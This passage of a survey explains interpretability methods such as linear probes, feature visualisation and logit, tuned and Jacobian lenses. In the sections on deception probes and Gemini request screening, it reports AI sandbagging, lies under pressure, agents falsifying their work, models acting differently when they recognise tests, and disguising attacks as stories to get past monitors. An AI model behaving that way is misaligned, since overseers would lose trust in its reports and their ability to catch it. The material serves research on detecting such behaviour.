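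A successful linear probe therefore shows that the network represents a property in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. To find out how much the network contributed, a researcher can compare the probe with one trained on the raw input or an earlier layer. In ELMo, the description length of the real tags fell from 173 kilobits with the starting word vectors to 96 kilobits with the first layer.

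A probe can score well even on layers that were never trained. In another set of experiments, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. A probe on this network's first layer still reached 95.7% accuracy on grammatical tags, compared with 97.8% for the trained network and 91.3% for the word vectors alone. Mixing in information from neighbouring words helps a probe even when the mixing is random, so reporting only the 97.8% would overstate the effect of training.

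### Removing what a probe has found

None of these controls shows whether the network uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by removing properties from the activations of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, and checking whether the model became worse at predicting words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to detect it, removed the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label.

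In the two-number example, one round is enough. Removing the direction (2, −3) leaves only each point's position along (3, 2), the direction at right angles to it. The class A points are at 8 and 14 on this line, and the class B points are at 9 and 13. Both classes average 11, and no single threshold separates them. But labeling a point A when it is more than 2.5 away from 11, and B otherwise, still gets all four right. Removing everything that linear probes can find may therefore leave information that later layers can use, since those layers aren't linear.

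Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because its input included them. After each removal, Elazar and colleagues compared the damage to its predictions with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common label) | Words predicted after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
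| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could accurately detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information from BERT's activations slightly improved its performance. Probes detected parts of speech with similar accuracy, and removing that information made BERT perform much worse. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation across six properties between how well a probe detected a property and how much removing it hurt BERT's performance, though six is a small number for such a test.

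The last two rows are harder to interpret because removing detailed parts of speech deleted 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing grammatical roles deleted 738. Deleting 738 random dimensions was almost as harmful, so the result for grammatical roles is weak evidence that BERT relies on them in particular. For detailed parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct tags and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7%, which suggests that the missing tags had caused most of the damage.

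The phrase results apply only to BERT's last layer, and the model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The results also changed when Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its original training. Removing information about where phrases start then lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. So a property that is useless for one task can be slightly useful for another, even at the same layer.

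### Probes for almost any concept

If the goal is only to monitor a model, it may not matter whether the model uses the information the probe reads. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025 preprint; published in *Science* in February 2026) describes a general method for detecting concepts such as toxicity or made-up facts with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

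One method trains a nonlinear predictor, called a recursive feature machine, at each layer. It measures which changes to the activation would alter the prediction the most, gives those directions more weight, and trains the predictor again. The direction with the most weight at the end is that layer's concept vector. A final classifier combines the readings from all the layers.

On HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and made-up answers, the method reached 93.8% accuracy using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Asking Llama directly whether an answer was made up gave 60.0%, and asking OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o gave 65.2%. Beaglehole and colleagues take results like these as evidence that models' activations contain information missing from their answers.

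The comparison with GPT-4o favours the probe, because the probe was trained on about 12,000 labelled examples while GPT-4o had only a prompt. Some of the probe's 93.8% could come from the writing style of the benchmark's false answers. A classifier trained on the text alone would help to test this. The sophisticated method also made little difference here, since an ordinary logistic probe on the best single layer reached 92.8%.

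Combining layers made more difference when Beaglehole and colleagues applied directions learned from question answering to made-up content in general. The best combination reached 84.6%, compared with 71.0% for the single-layer logistic probe. On FAVA, another benchmark of made-up content, the method scored 68.4% and GPT-4o scored 66.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers couldn't test the approach on closed commercial models such as Claude, according to UC San Diego, where some of them work.

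### When the data change

Probes usually do worse on data that differ from their training examples. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. On new prompts from the same datasets, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. When they tested on a dataset left out of training, the AUROC of five types of probe fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, and accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%, because the probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets.

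Typing mistakes can also make a probe miss malicious prompts. David and colleagues made an average of 3.3 small changes per prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key or swapping a question mark for a full stop. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the linear probe caught 85.4% of the altered malicious prompts, down from 97.4% without the changes. A typo turned the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, but most of the effect faded within about ten tokens. The probe read only the last token of the message, so mistakes near the end did the most harm. Adding a short fixed piece of text after the message and reading the activation there reduced the drop in detection from 12 percentage points to 0.6.

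Activations often still encode a property when a probe for it fails on new data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes did badly on new kinds of task, but probes trained on each new task did well. The activations still encoded correctness, but in a different way. A probe's failure on new data is therefore good evidence against relying on that probe, but poor evidence that the model doesn't encode the property.

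A probe can score lower on new data because those data contain less information about what it predicts. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a probe explained 64% of the variation in a statistical quantity on familiar data and 40% on shifted data. From these scores alone, a researcher couldn't tell whether the model's activations had become worse or the shifted data carried less information about the quantity. The researcher has to estimate the best possible score on each dataset before blaming the model.

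Some probes generalize better. *Legible Failures* (2026) used probes to detect when models mix up which items in a text go together. A probe trained once predicted the models' errors better than their own confidence did, and it kept this advantage in all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material changed. When two of these changed at once, it kept the advantage in five models. The task stayed the same throughout, which probably made these changes easier to handle than a new kind of dataset.

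### Looking for deception

A deception probe has to work on data unlike its training examples, because nobody has a large collection of real cases in which a model deceived its users. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one on simple facts instead, using a method described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). They told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then followed either instruction with the same statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe couldn't just check whether it was true.

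This probe transferred well, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). But it raised false alarms on honest answers, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues used the same recipe on Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on lies told under pressure. The last score is worse than guessing because the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Using a different model may explain part of the gap from the original results. Probes trained on examples from each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore did differ between honest and deceptive answers, but the probes lacked one direction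 that worked for every kind of lie.

Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer. Picking the best instruction for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average AUROC to 0.797, while a single instruction chosen in advance reached 0.721. They recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it.

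A probe with a high AUROC can still be a weak detector. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting AI agents that falsify their work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of falsifications when it raised false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, and 18.9% when it raised them on 1%. At the 2% rate, a monitor checking 100,000 turns, 100 of which involve falsification, would catch about 57 falsifications and raise about 2,000 false alarms. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would cause far more false alarms than anyone could investigate.

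A related problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, describes a probe for this awareness. The probe's direction was the difference between the mean activations on prompts that said the situation was a test and on prompts that described the same situation without saying so. Anthropic calls the probe "somewhat noisy" and found that it agreed only weakly with an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in words. The report's headline figure, that 7.6% of turns in its automated audits showed awareness of being tested, comes from the verbaliser and from reading the responses, not from the probe. Anthropic used the probe mainly as a second opinion and was more confident about a transcript when both methods flagged it.

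Anthropic suppressed three related directions in an early version of the model to see whether such awareness affects behavior. Misaligned behavior in the audits rose moderately. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than any probe's score.

### Screening requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings shaped the probes that now run in Gemini. Probes are attractive mainly because Gemini computes its activations anyway, so running one takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for another language model to read each request.

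The paper's simplest probe gave each token a score, w·x, and averaged the scores over the whole prompt. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, in which the harmful request accompanied large amounts of ordinary code. It missed more of the long attacks because the many low-scoring tokens pulled the average down. If 20 tokens score 10 and 80 score −1, the average is 1.2, and a threshold of 0 catches the attack. If the same 20 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens and the rest score −1, the average is about −1, and the probe misses the attack.

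Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but can cause false alarms on long prompts. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a version that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 8.58% of short attacks and 3.03% of long ones, and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

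They also combined a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the roughly 8% for which the probe's score is inconclusive. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. Neither reliably detects disguised requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42.46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%.

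## What can be learned from the inputs that excite a unit most?

A researcher has to pick a property before training a probe. Researchers can instead pick a part of the network, usually called a unit, and look for the inputs that make it respond most strongly. A unit can be a single neuron, a direction, or, in an image network, a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same weights to different parts of the image.

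To find out what a unit detects, researchers can collect its top examples, the inputs in a dataset that excite it most, as they did for InceptionV1's neurons. These are real inputs, but they often contain things that merely accompany whatever the unit detects. If a unit's top photographs all show tower blocks against a blue sky, it could be responding to the towers, the sky or the edge between them. Feature visualisation instead computes a new input that excites the unit as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that this helps to separate what causes the response from what accompanies it.

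### From noise to a picture

During training, the inputs stay fixed while the weights change. In feature visualisation, the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The program starts with an image of random noise and computes the gradient, which shows how much the unit's activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. It changes the pixels a little in that direction and repeats:

x_new = x + η ∇ₓ[a(x) − λR(x)]

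Here x is the list of pixel values, a(x) is the unit's activation, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and η is the step size. R(x) is a penalty for some unwanted quality of the image, and λ is the penalty's weight.

Suppose an image has two pixels and a unit's activation is three times the first pixel plus the second. Both pixels start at 0.1, and η is 0.1. Without a penalty, each step adds 0.3 to the first pixel and 0.1 to the second, so after three steps the image is (1.0, 0.4). If R is the squared difference between the pixels and λ is 1, the image after three steps is about (0.90, 0.50). The penalty lowers the final activation from 3.4 to about 3.2 but makes the image smoother.

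Without any constraint, the method mostly produces fine-grained patterns that excite the unit but look like noise to a person. *Feature Visualization* relates them to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers don't fully understand why the patterns form, but part of the cause seems to be that many image networks process an image in overlapping patches that start more than one pixel apart. For example, if each patch is three pixels wide and a new one starts at every second pixel, pixel 3 belongs to two patches, while pixels 2 and 4 belong to one each. If all the weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large at pixel 3 as at its neighbours. Each step therefore changes some pixels more than others, which produces stripes, or a checkerboard in two dimensions.

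Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2009 with hardly any constraints, and much of the later work went into finding better constraints. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, as in the example above. This reduces the noise but also weakens real edges. In the same year, Mordvintsev and colleagues shifted the image at random before each step. Moving the image by one pixel puts a checkerboard out of line with the network's patches but leaves an eye recognisable. Small rotations and changes of size work in the same way.

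Another remedy is to store the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. Broad waves account for most of the variation in natural images, and rescaling the waves to match that pattern makes broad shapes grow faster than fine noise. This changes the route the program takes and may change which of the highest-activation images it reaches, but those images stay the same. *Feature Visualization* combined these waves with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, and ran most of its visualisations for 2,560 steps.

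The most realistic pictures come from methods that search only among the outputs of a second network trained to generate photographs, as Nguyen and colleagues did in 2016. But a viewer can't easily tell which details excite the unit and which the generator added.

A single picture can also miss much of what a unit responds to. Researchers therefore compute several pictures at once and add a diversity term, which lowers the score when the pictures have similar textures. For one channel in InceptionV1, the ordinary method produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the pictures made with the diversity term had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responds mainly to fur. Real photographs that excited the channel were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur. For the cat-and-car neuron, pictures made with the diversity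 term showed cats, foxes and cars. However, the term can also add irrelevant details, including eyes, because it forces the pictures to differ.

### Can people use the pictures to predict a unit's response?

A convincing picture may not help anyone understand the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. For a channel in InceptionV1, each participant saw reference images that excited it strongly and others that excited it very little. These were photographs in some trials and computed pictures in others. The participant then chose which of two new photographs excited the channel more, a choice that guessing would get right 50% of the time.

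| Reference images | Participants | Correct with photographs | Correct with computed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest | 23 | 73% | about 65% |

The computed pictures clearly helped, because people who saw no reference images scored close to 50%. Photographs helped more, and in the first experiment people also answered 3.7 seconds faster with them. If the participants in that experiment guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with computed pictures. Experts did no better than other people, and channels that researchers had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

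Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues argue that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images. This is reasonable for a network that sorts photographs, but the test doesn't show which method is better for other purposes, such as predicting responses to unusual inputs.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same kind of test on nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. People scored about 80% with photographs for every network, and computed pictures never worked better than photographs. The newest architectures did slightly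 worse than InceptionV1. The researchers didn't test computed pictures for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them. Ghiasi and colleagues had proposed a method, but Zimmermann and colleagues thought one of its steps was hard to justify.

The lack of improvement is some evidence against superposition as the cause of mixed meanings, although larger networks may also learn more features and again have too few units for them. The low scores of modern networks are hard to reconcile with Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer he found almost completely readable. But he relied on Goodfire's judgement, while Zimmermann and colleagues asked strangers to make predictions. Running the two-choice test on his retrained network would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference in method.

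Even the 80% score makes the units seem clearer than they are, because the test used the photographs with the most extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations. These still excited the unit more than almost all others, but scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to 50% when they were computed pictures. The researchers considered whether the new photographs were a separate group that excites the unit for a different reason. The activations formed a single, smoothly tapering hump, which makes two separate groups less likely but doesn't rule them out, because overlapping groups can also produce such a hump.

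### What a maximum leaves out

You can learn very little about a function's other values from its highest point. Suppose one unit's activation is x and another's is x¹⁰, where x is some property of the image that ranges from 0 to 1. Both units reach their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so feature visualisation would give the same pictures for both. But at x = 0.8, the first unit's activation is 0.8 and the second's is about 0.11.

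Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Don't trust your eyes*. For neural networks as a class, knowing the highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them doesn't guarantee a better prediction for a new input than always guessing the midpoint. It doesn't even guarantee that someone can tell whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proof concerns the worst case, and people in the earlier experiments did better than chance, so real units are evidently more regular than that. But this regularity depends on how networks happen to turn out, so a researcher has to check it for each unit.

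Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary network processes computed pictures the same way as photographs. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class, such as "cat". If the computed picture for "cat" explained how the network recognises cats, it should produce activations similar to those for cat photographs in the earlier layers too. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The computed pictures scored around 0 for the first two thirds of the layers, so the activations for the computed cat picture were no more like those for a cat photograph than those for a pizza photograph. The similarity rose only in the last third.

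A computed picture can therefore excite a unit without showing how photographs normally excite it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these pictures to come up with ideas about a unit, but not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples as well. They also built networks whose computed pictures showed whatever the researchers chose, while the networks' responses to photographs hardly changed, so an outside inspector can't rely on such pictures alone.

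### One neuron, three meanings

Real examples have a different weakness, which is that the pattern they suggest can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at number 221 of the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest values were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had used only one of these datasets could have confidently given the number a clear label that didn't fit the other two.

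The researchers then had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for single units, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions, which there is no reason to expect to be meaningful. On average, each unit had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

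Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar activations tend to be about similar things, so the ones furthest along any direction often share a subject. Which subject they share depends on the dataset. People also see patterns where there are none, and some annotators found far more patterns than others did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call these 768 numbers neurons, but they are the layer's output and are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons inside an MLP block. The stream's axes need not mean anything on their own, so it makes sense that they did no better than random directions. The illusion may be weaker for MLP neurons, but the basic problem still applies, because you can't discover that a neuron responds to songs from a dataset that contains none.

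### Looking at the whole range

Using several datasets and looking beyond the top examples both help with this. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each dataset into five equal groups, from the lowest activations to the highest, and counted how often a word appeared in each group. If the count rises or falls at every step, the word is related to the activation across its whole range. Five counts in random order would do this 1.7% of the time. In a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the pairs of a word and a unit passed the test, but only 1.9% passed it in all four datasets. That is far more than chance would produce, so some directions in BERT have a consistent meaning. But top examples from one dataset are a poor way to find them.

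Strong activations are also rare, so a label that fits them may not fit most of what makes a unit fire. For example, a neuron might have an activation above 8 on 1,000 tokens, 95% of which are about songs, and between 2 and 8 on another 100,000 tokens, 10% of which are about songs. The top examples make it look like a song neuron, but only about 11% of the 101,000 tokens are about songs. To notice this, a researcher has to sample tokens from each part of the activation range and track how common each part is.

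Researchers can divide a neuron's range of activations by percentile, so that each group contains equally many tokens, or by activation size. The choice matters for a neuron that barely activates on 99% of tokens, because nearly every percentile group would contain only those tokens. Cammarata prefers not to impose one scheme on all neurons. In his experience, looking at weaker activations usually adds related things, as it did for the Titanic neuron, and doesn't make a clear neuron look arbitrary.

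### Images made for brain cells

Neuroscientists also need to find out what a cell responds to, but they can show an animal only a few thousand images and can't compute a gradient through a brain. One solution is to train an artificial network to predict the responses of real cells, compute the images that excite the network's version of each cell, and show these images to the animal.

Researchers recorded more than 2,000 cells per mouse in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, while showing the mice 5,000 photographs. Overnight, they trained a network on the responses and used it to compute, for each of 150 cells, an image that should excite the cell most. They showed these images to the same cells over the following days. They also searched 5,000 new photographs for the patch that should excite each cell most. In one mouse, 114 of the 150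 cells responded more strongly to the computed image than to the best patch. The difference was statistically significant for 52 of them, while 11 other cells responded significantly more to the patch. The network predicted that, for a typical cell, only about two of the 5,000 patches would produce at least three quarters of the response to the computed image.

Many of the computed images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, whereas these cells, according to textbooks, respond best to simple striped edges. Of the 150 cells, 131 responded more strongly to the computed images than to the best striped pattern. The test is more demanding than most visualisations of artificial networks, because the images had to excite real cells that the researchers could only model approximately.

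*Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) used a similar method on V4, a later visual area in primates. The synthesized images pushed activity at chosen sites above naturally occurring levels. They could also control several sites partly independently, even when those sites responded to overlapping parts of the view.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for images that excite visual neurons, without using a model of the cells. They started with 40 images, each made by a generator network from a list of 4,096 numbers. They showed the images to a monkey and measured how strongly a site in its inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, responded to each. A program then kept the ten best lists unchanged and made 30 new ones by combining and randomly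 altering the lists, favouring those that had produced strong responses. They repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours.

The evolved images became significantly more effective at exciting the cells in 45 of 46 experiments. The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. One cell's evolved image showed a brown shape topped by a pinkish region with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the same cell responded most to monkeys' faces and torsos, which suggests what the shape might represent. However, the image generator had been trained on photographs, so it may be responsible for some of the evolved images' natural look.

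Later experiments found that one image can't summarise a brain cell any better than it can an artificial one. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers made images that differed from a cell's most exciting image but still excited it strongly. Randomly changing the most exciting image, even by a smaller amount, produced a response only 55% as strong. The cells therefore tolerated large changes of some kinds but not small changes of others, which the single best image could not have shown. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes computing both the most and least exciting images for cells in monkeys, because many of these cells respond at least weakly to most images and their weak responses can also follow a pattern.

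### Why text is harder than images

Feature visualisation relies on changing the input in tiny steps. A pixel can become 1% brighter, and the result is still an image. But text consists of separate tokens, and no token lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". A language model turns each token into a vector, which a program can adjust along the gradient, but the adjusted vector usually doesn't match any token. Suppose the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the program finds that a neuron responds most strongly at (0.5, 0.5). No token has this vector, and the neuron may not respond at all to "cat" or "dog".

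It is impossible to try every text, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ sequences of ten tokens. The remedies for noisy images are also hard to apply to text. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels leaves its subject the same, but replacing one token with its neighbour in the vocabulary can turn a sentence into nonsense, and removing the word "not" can reverse its meaning.

Researchers who study language models therefore depend heavily on real text, with all the risks of relying on top examples. Another option is to have a language model write candidate texts, measure the neuron's response to each, and write new ones based on the best, much as Ponce and colleagues did with images. This requires no gradient and keeps the text readable. But if the model writing the texts starts from a description of the neuron, as in the tests by Tigges and colleagues, it will mostly produce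 text that fits the description and may never try the unrelated inputs that would show that the description is incomplete.

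## Can the output vocabulary be used to read the middle layers?

Every language model has a procedure for turning its last activation into word scores. Lenses apply this procedure to activations from the middle layers, with or without a correction. This avoids the difficult search for texts that excite a unit, and nobody has to choose a property or label examples first.

The procedure relies on a list of weights for each token in the vocabulary, called its word vector. The model normalises the last activation and takes its dot product with every word vector:

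scores = W · norm(h_final)

Here h_final is the last activation and each row of W is one word vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with the vectors cat (1, 0), dog (0, 1) and run (−1, 1), and the last activation is (2, 1). Leaving normalisation aside, the scores are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "run". Softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 71%.

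### Applying the last step early

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to the activation h_ℓ from a middle layer ℓ ("logit" is another word for a score before softmax):

logit lens = W · norm(h_ℓ)

The Hugging Face article *J-Space* (2026) explains that these are the scores the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Near the end of the network, they approximate the model's final scores fairly well, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and the last few layers add little.

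*J-Space* applies the logit lens to Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the top words were possible continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens gives wrong results when a middle layer stores information in a different form from the last layer. Suppose a middle layer stores the earlier state with its coordinates swapped, as (1, 2), and later layers add (1, −1) to turn it into (2, 1). At the middle layer, the logit lens gives "cat" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of 2, so its top word is "dog" instead of "cat". Multiplying the activation by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the coordinates back, which makes "cat" the top word again.

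### Learning a correction for each layer

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which learns a matrix A_ℓ and a constant list b_ℓ for every layer:

tuned lens = W · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. In the cat and dog example, A_ℓ would become the matrix that swaps the coordinates, given enough training data.

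But a lens trained to predict the model's answer may skip the steps that lead to it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on a question whose answer, "red", depended on first identifying Mars. From 38% of the way through the network, the tuned lens's top word was "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% it gave fragments such as "vah". In the earliest layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens almost entirely because of b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

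### Measuring the effect of a small change

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. They obtain its correction by measuring how changes in a middle layer affect the end of the network.

Suppose we add a change δ to the middle-layer activation at position t. The later layers turn it into a change in the final activation at t and at every later position t′. If δ is small enough, that final change is a matrix, called the Jacobian, multiplied by δ. Each entry of the Jacobian is a derivative, the rate at which one final coordinate changes with one middle-layer coordinate. In the example, raising the first middle-layer coordinate by 0.1 raises the second final coordinate by 0.1, and raising the second middle-layer coordinate by 0.1 raises the first final coordinate by 0.1. The Jacobian therefore has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is the correction we needed,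 and it didn't have to be trained to predict the answer.

In a real network, the Jacobian differs from one prompt and position to the next, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ from t onwards

Jacobian lens = W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

They used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. For a residual stream as wide as Llama's, J_ℓ would have about 67 million entries per layer, but researchers need to compute it only once per model.

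Averaging over prompts matters because an activation's effect on a single prompt depends on the context. Strengthening the "France" direction favors "Paris" if the text is about capitals and "French" if it is about languages. Suppose that on each of ten prompts, strengthening it raises the score of "France" by 0.3 and the score of one other word by 0.9, with a different other word each time. The other word gains more on any single prompt, but averaged over all ten, "France" gains 0.3 and each of the others gains 0.09, so the lens outputs "France". Averaging mostly cancels the effects of particular contexts and leaves the word that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

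Including later positions matters too, because a model often prepares information well before it needs it. In one of the invited replies that Anthropic published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda gives the example of a model that reads "Michael Jordan" and immediately recalls basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. Nanda also explains why the tuned lens jumps ahead to the answer. It learns what usually follows when a model is representing spiders, which includes "eight". The Jacobian lens measures how the output changes when the activations on an arbitrary text move slightly towards "spider", and most texts don't continue with a question about legs.

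The averaged matrix also gives every word its own direction in the middle layer. If u is a word's vector, its direction is J_ℓᵀu, where ᵀ swaps the matrix's rows and columns. For "cat" this is (0, 1), and its dot product with (1, 2) is 2, the correct score. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a word's direction is also the one in which a small step raises the word's score fastest on average.

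The lens is still an approximation, because a derivative describes small changes but the lens multiplies the whole activation by J_ℓ. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyzed the resulting bias and concluded that the lens mostly reflects a few concepts the model is likely to express soon. They also proposed a modified lens that finds the correct intermediate concepts more often.

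Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six kinds of prompt for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The concept was neither in the prompt nor the next word. The Jacobian lens revealed the concept most reliably on all six, with a small lead over the logit lens on two-step factual questions and a large one on poetry and arithmetic. But the Jacobian lens was the worst at predicting the model's next word, and the tuned lens was the best.

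### Changing a step the model never writes down

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the top reading in Claude Opus 4.5 was first 21, then 42, then the answer, 49.

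Such readings could be a by-product of a computation elsewhere, so the researchers also changed the activations. They measured how much of each of two word directions an activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and did not change anything at right angles to both directions. In the example, the middle-layer directions are (0, 1) for "cat" and (1, 0) for "dog", and the activation (1, 2) contains 2 of "cat" and 1 of "dog". The swap changes it to (2, 1). The later layers turn this into (1, 2), and the model outputs "dog".

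Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, the predicted new answer ranked first after such swaps in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping intermediate concepts, such as the animal, took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping answers, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer at that point. If the animal swap changed the answer directly, because the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

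The lens can also show words the model plans to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the second line began. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

### One country for another

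Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the same France-to-China swap in four prompts. The model answered with Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan, so four different computations had used the altered direction. If the model had stored a separate copy of "France" for every kind of question, a single swap could have changed only one kind of answer.

The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and numbers, with four kinds of question about each. The swap put the predicted answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. The average hides large differences:

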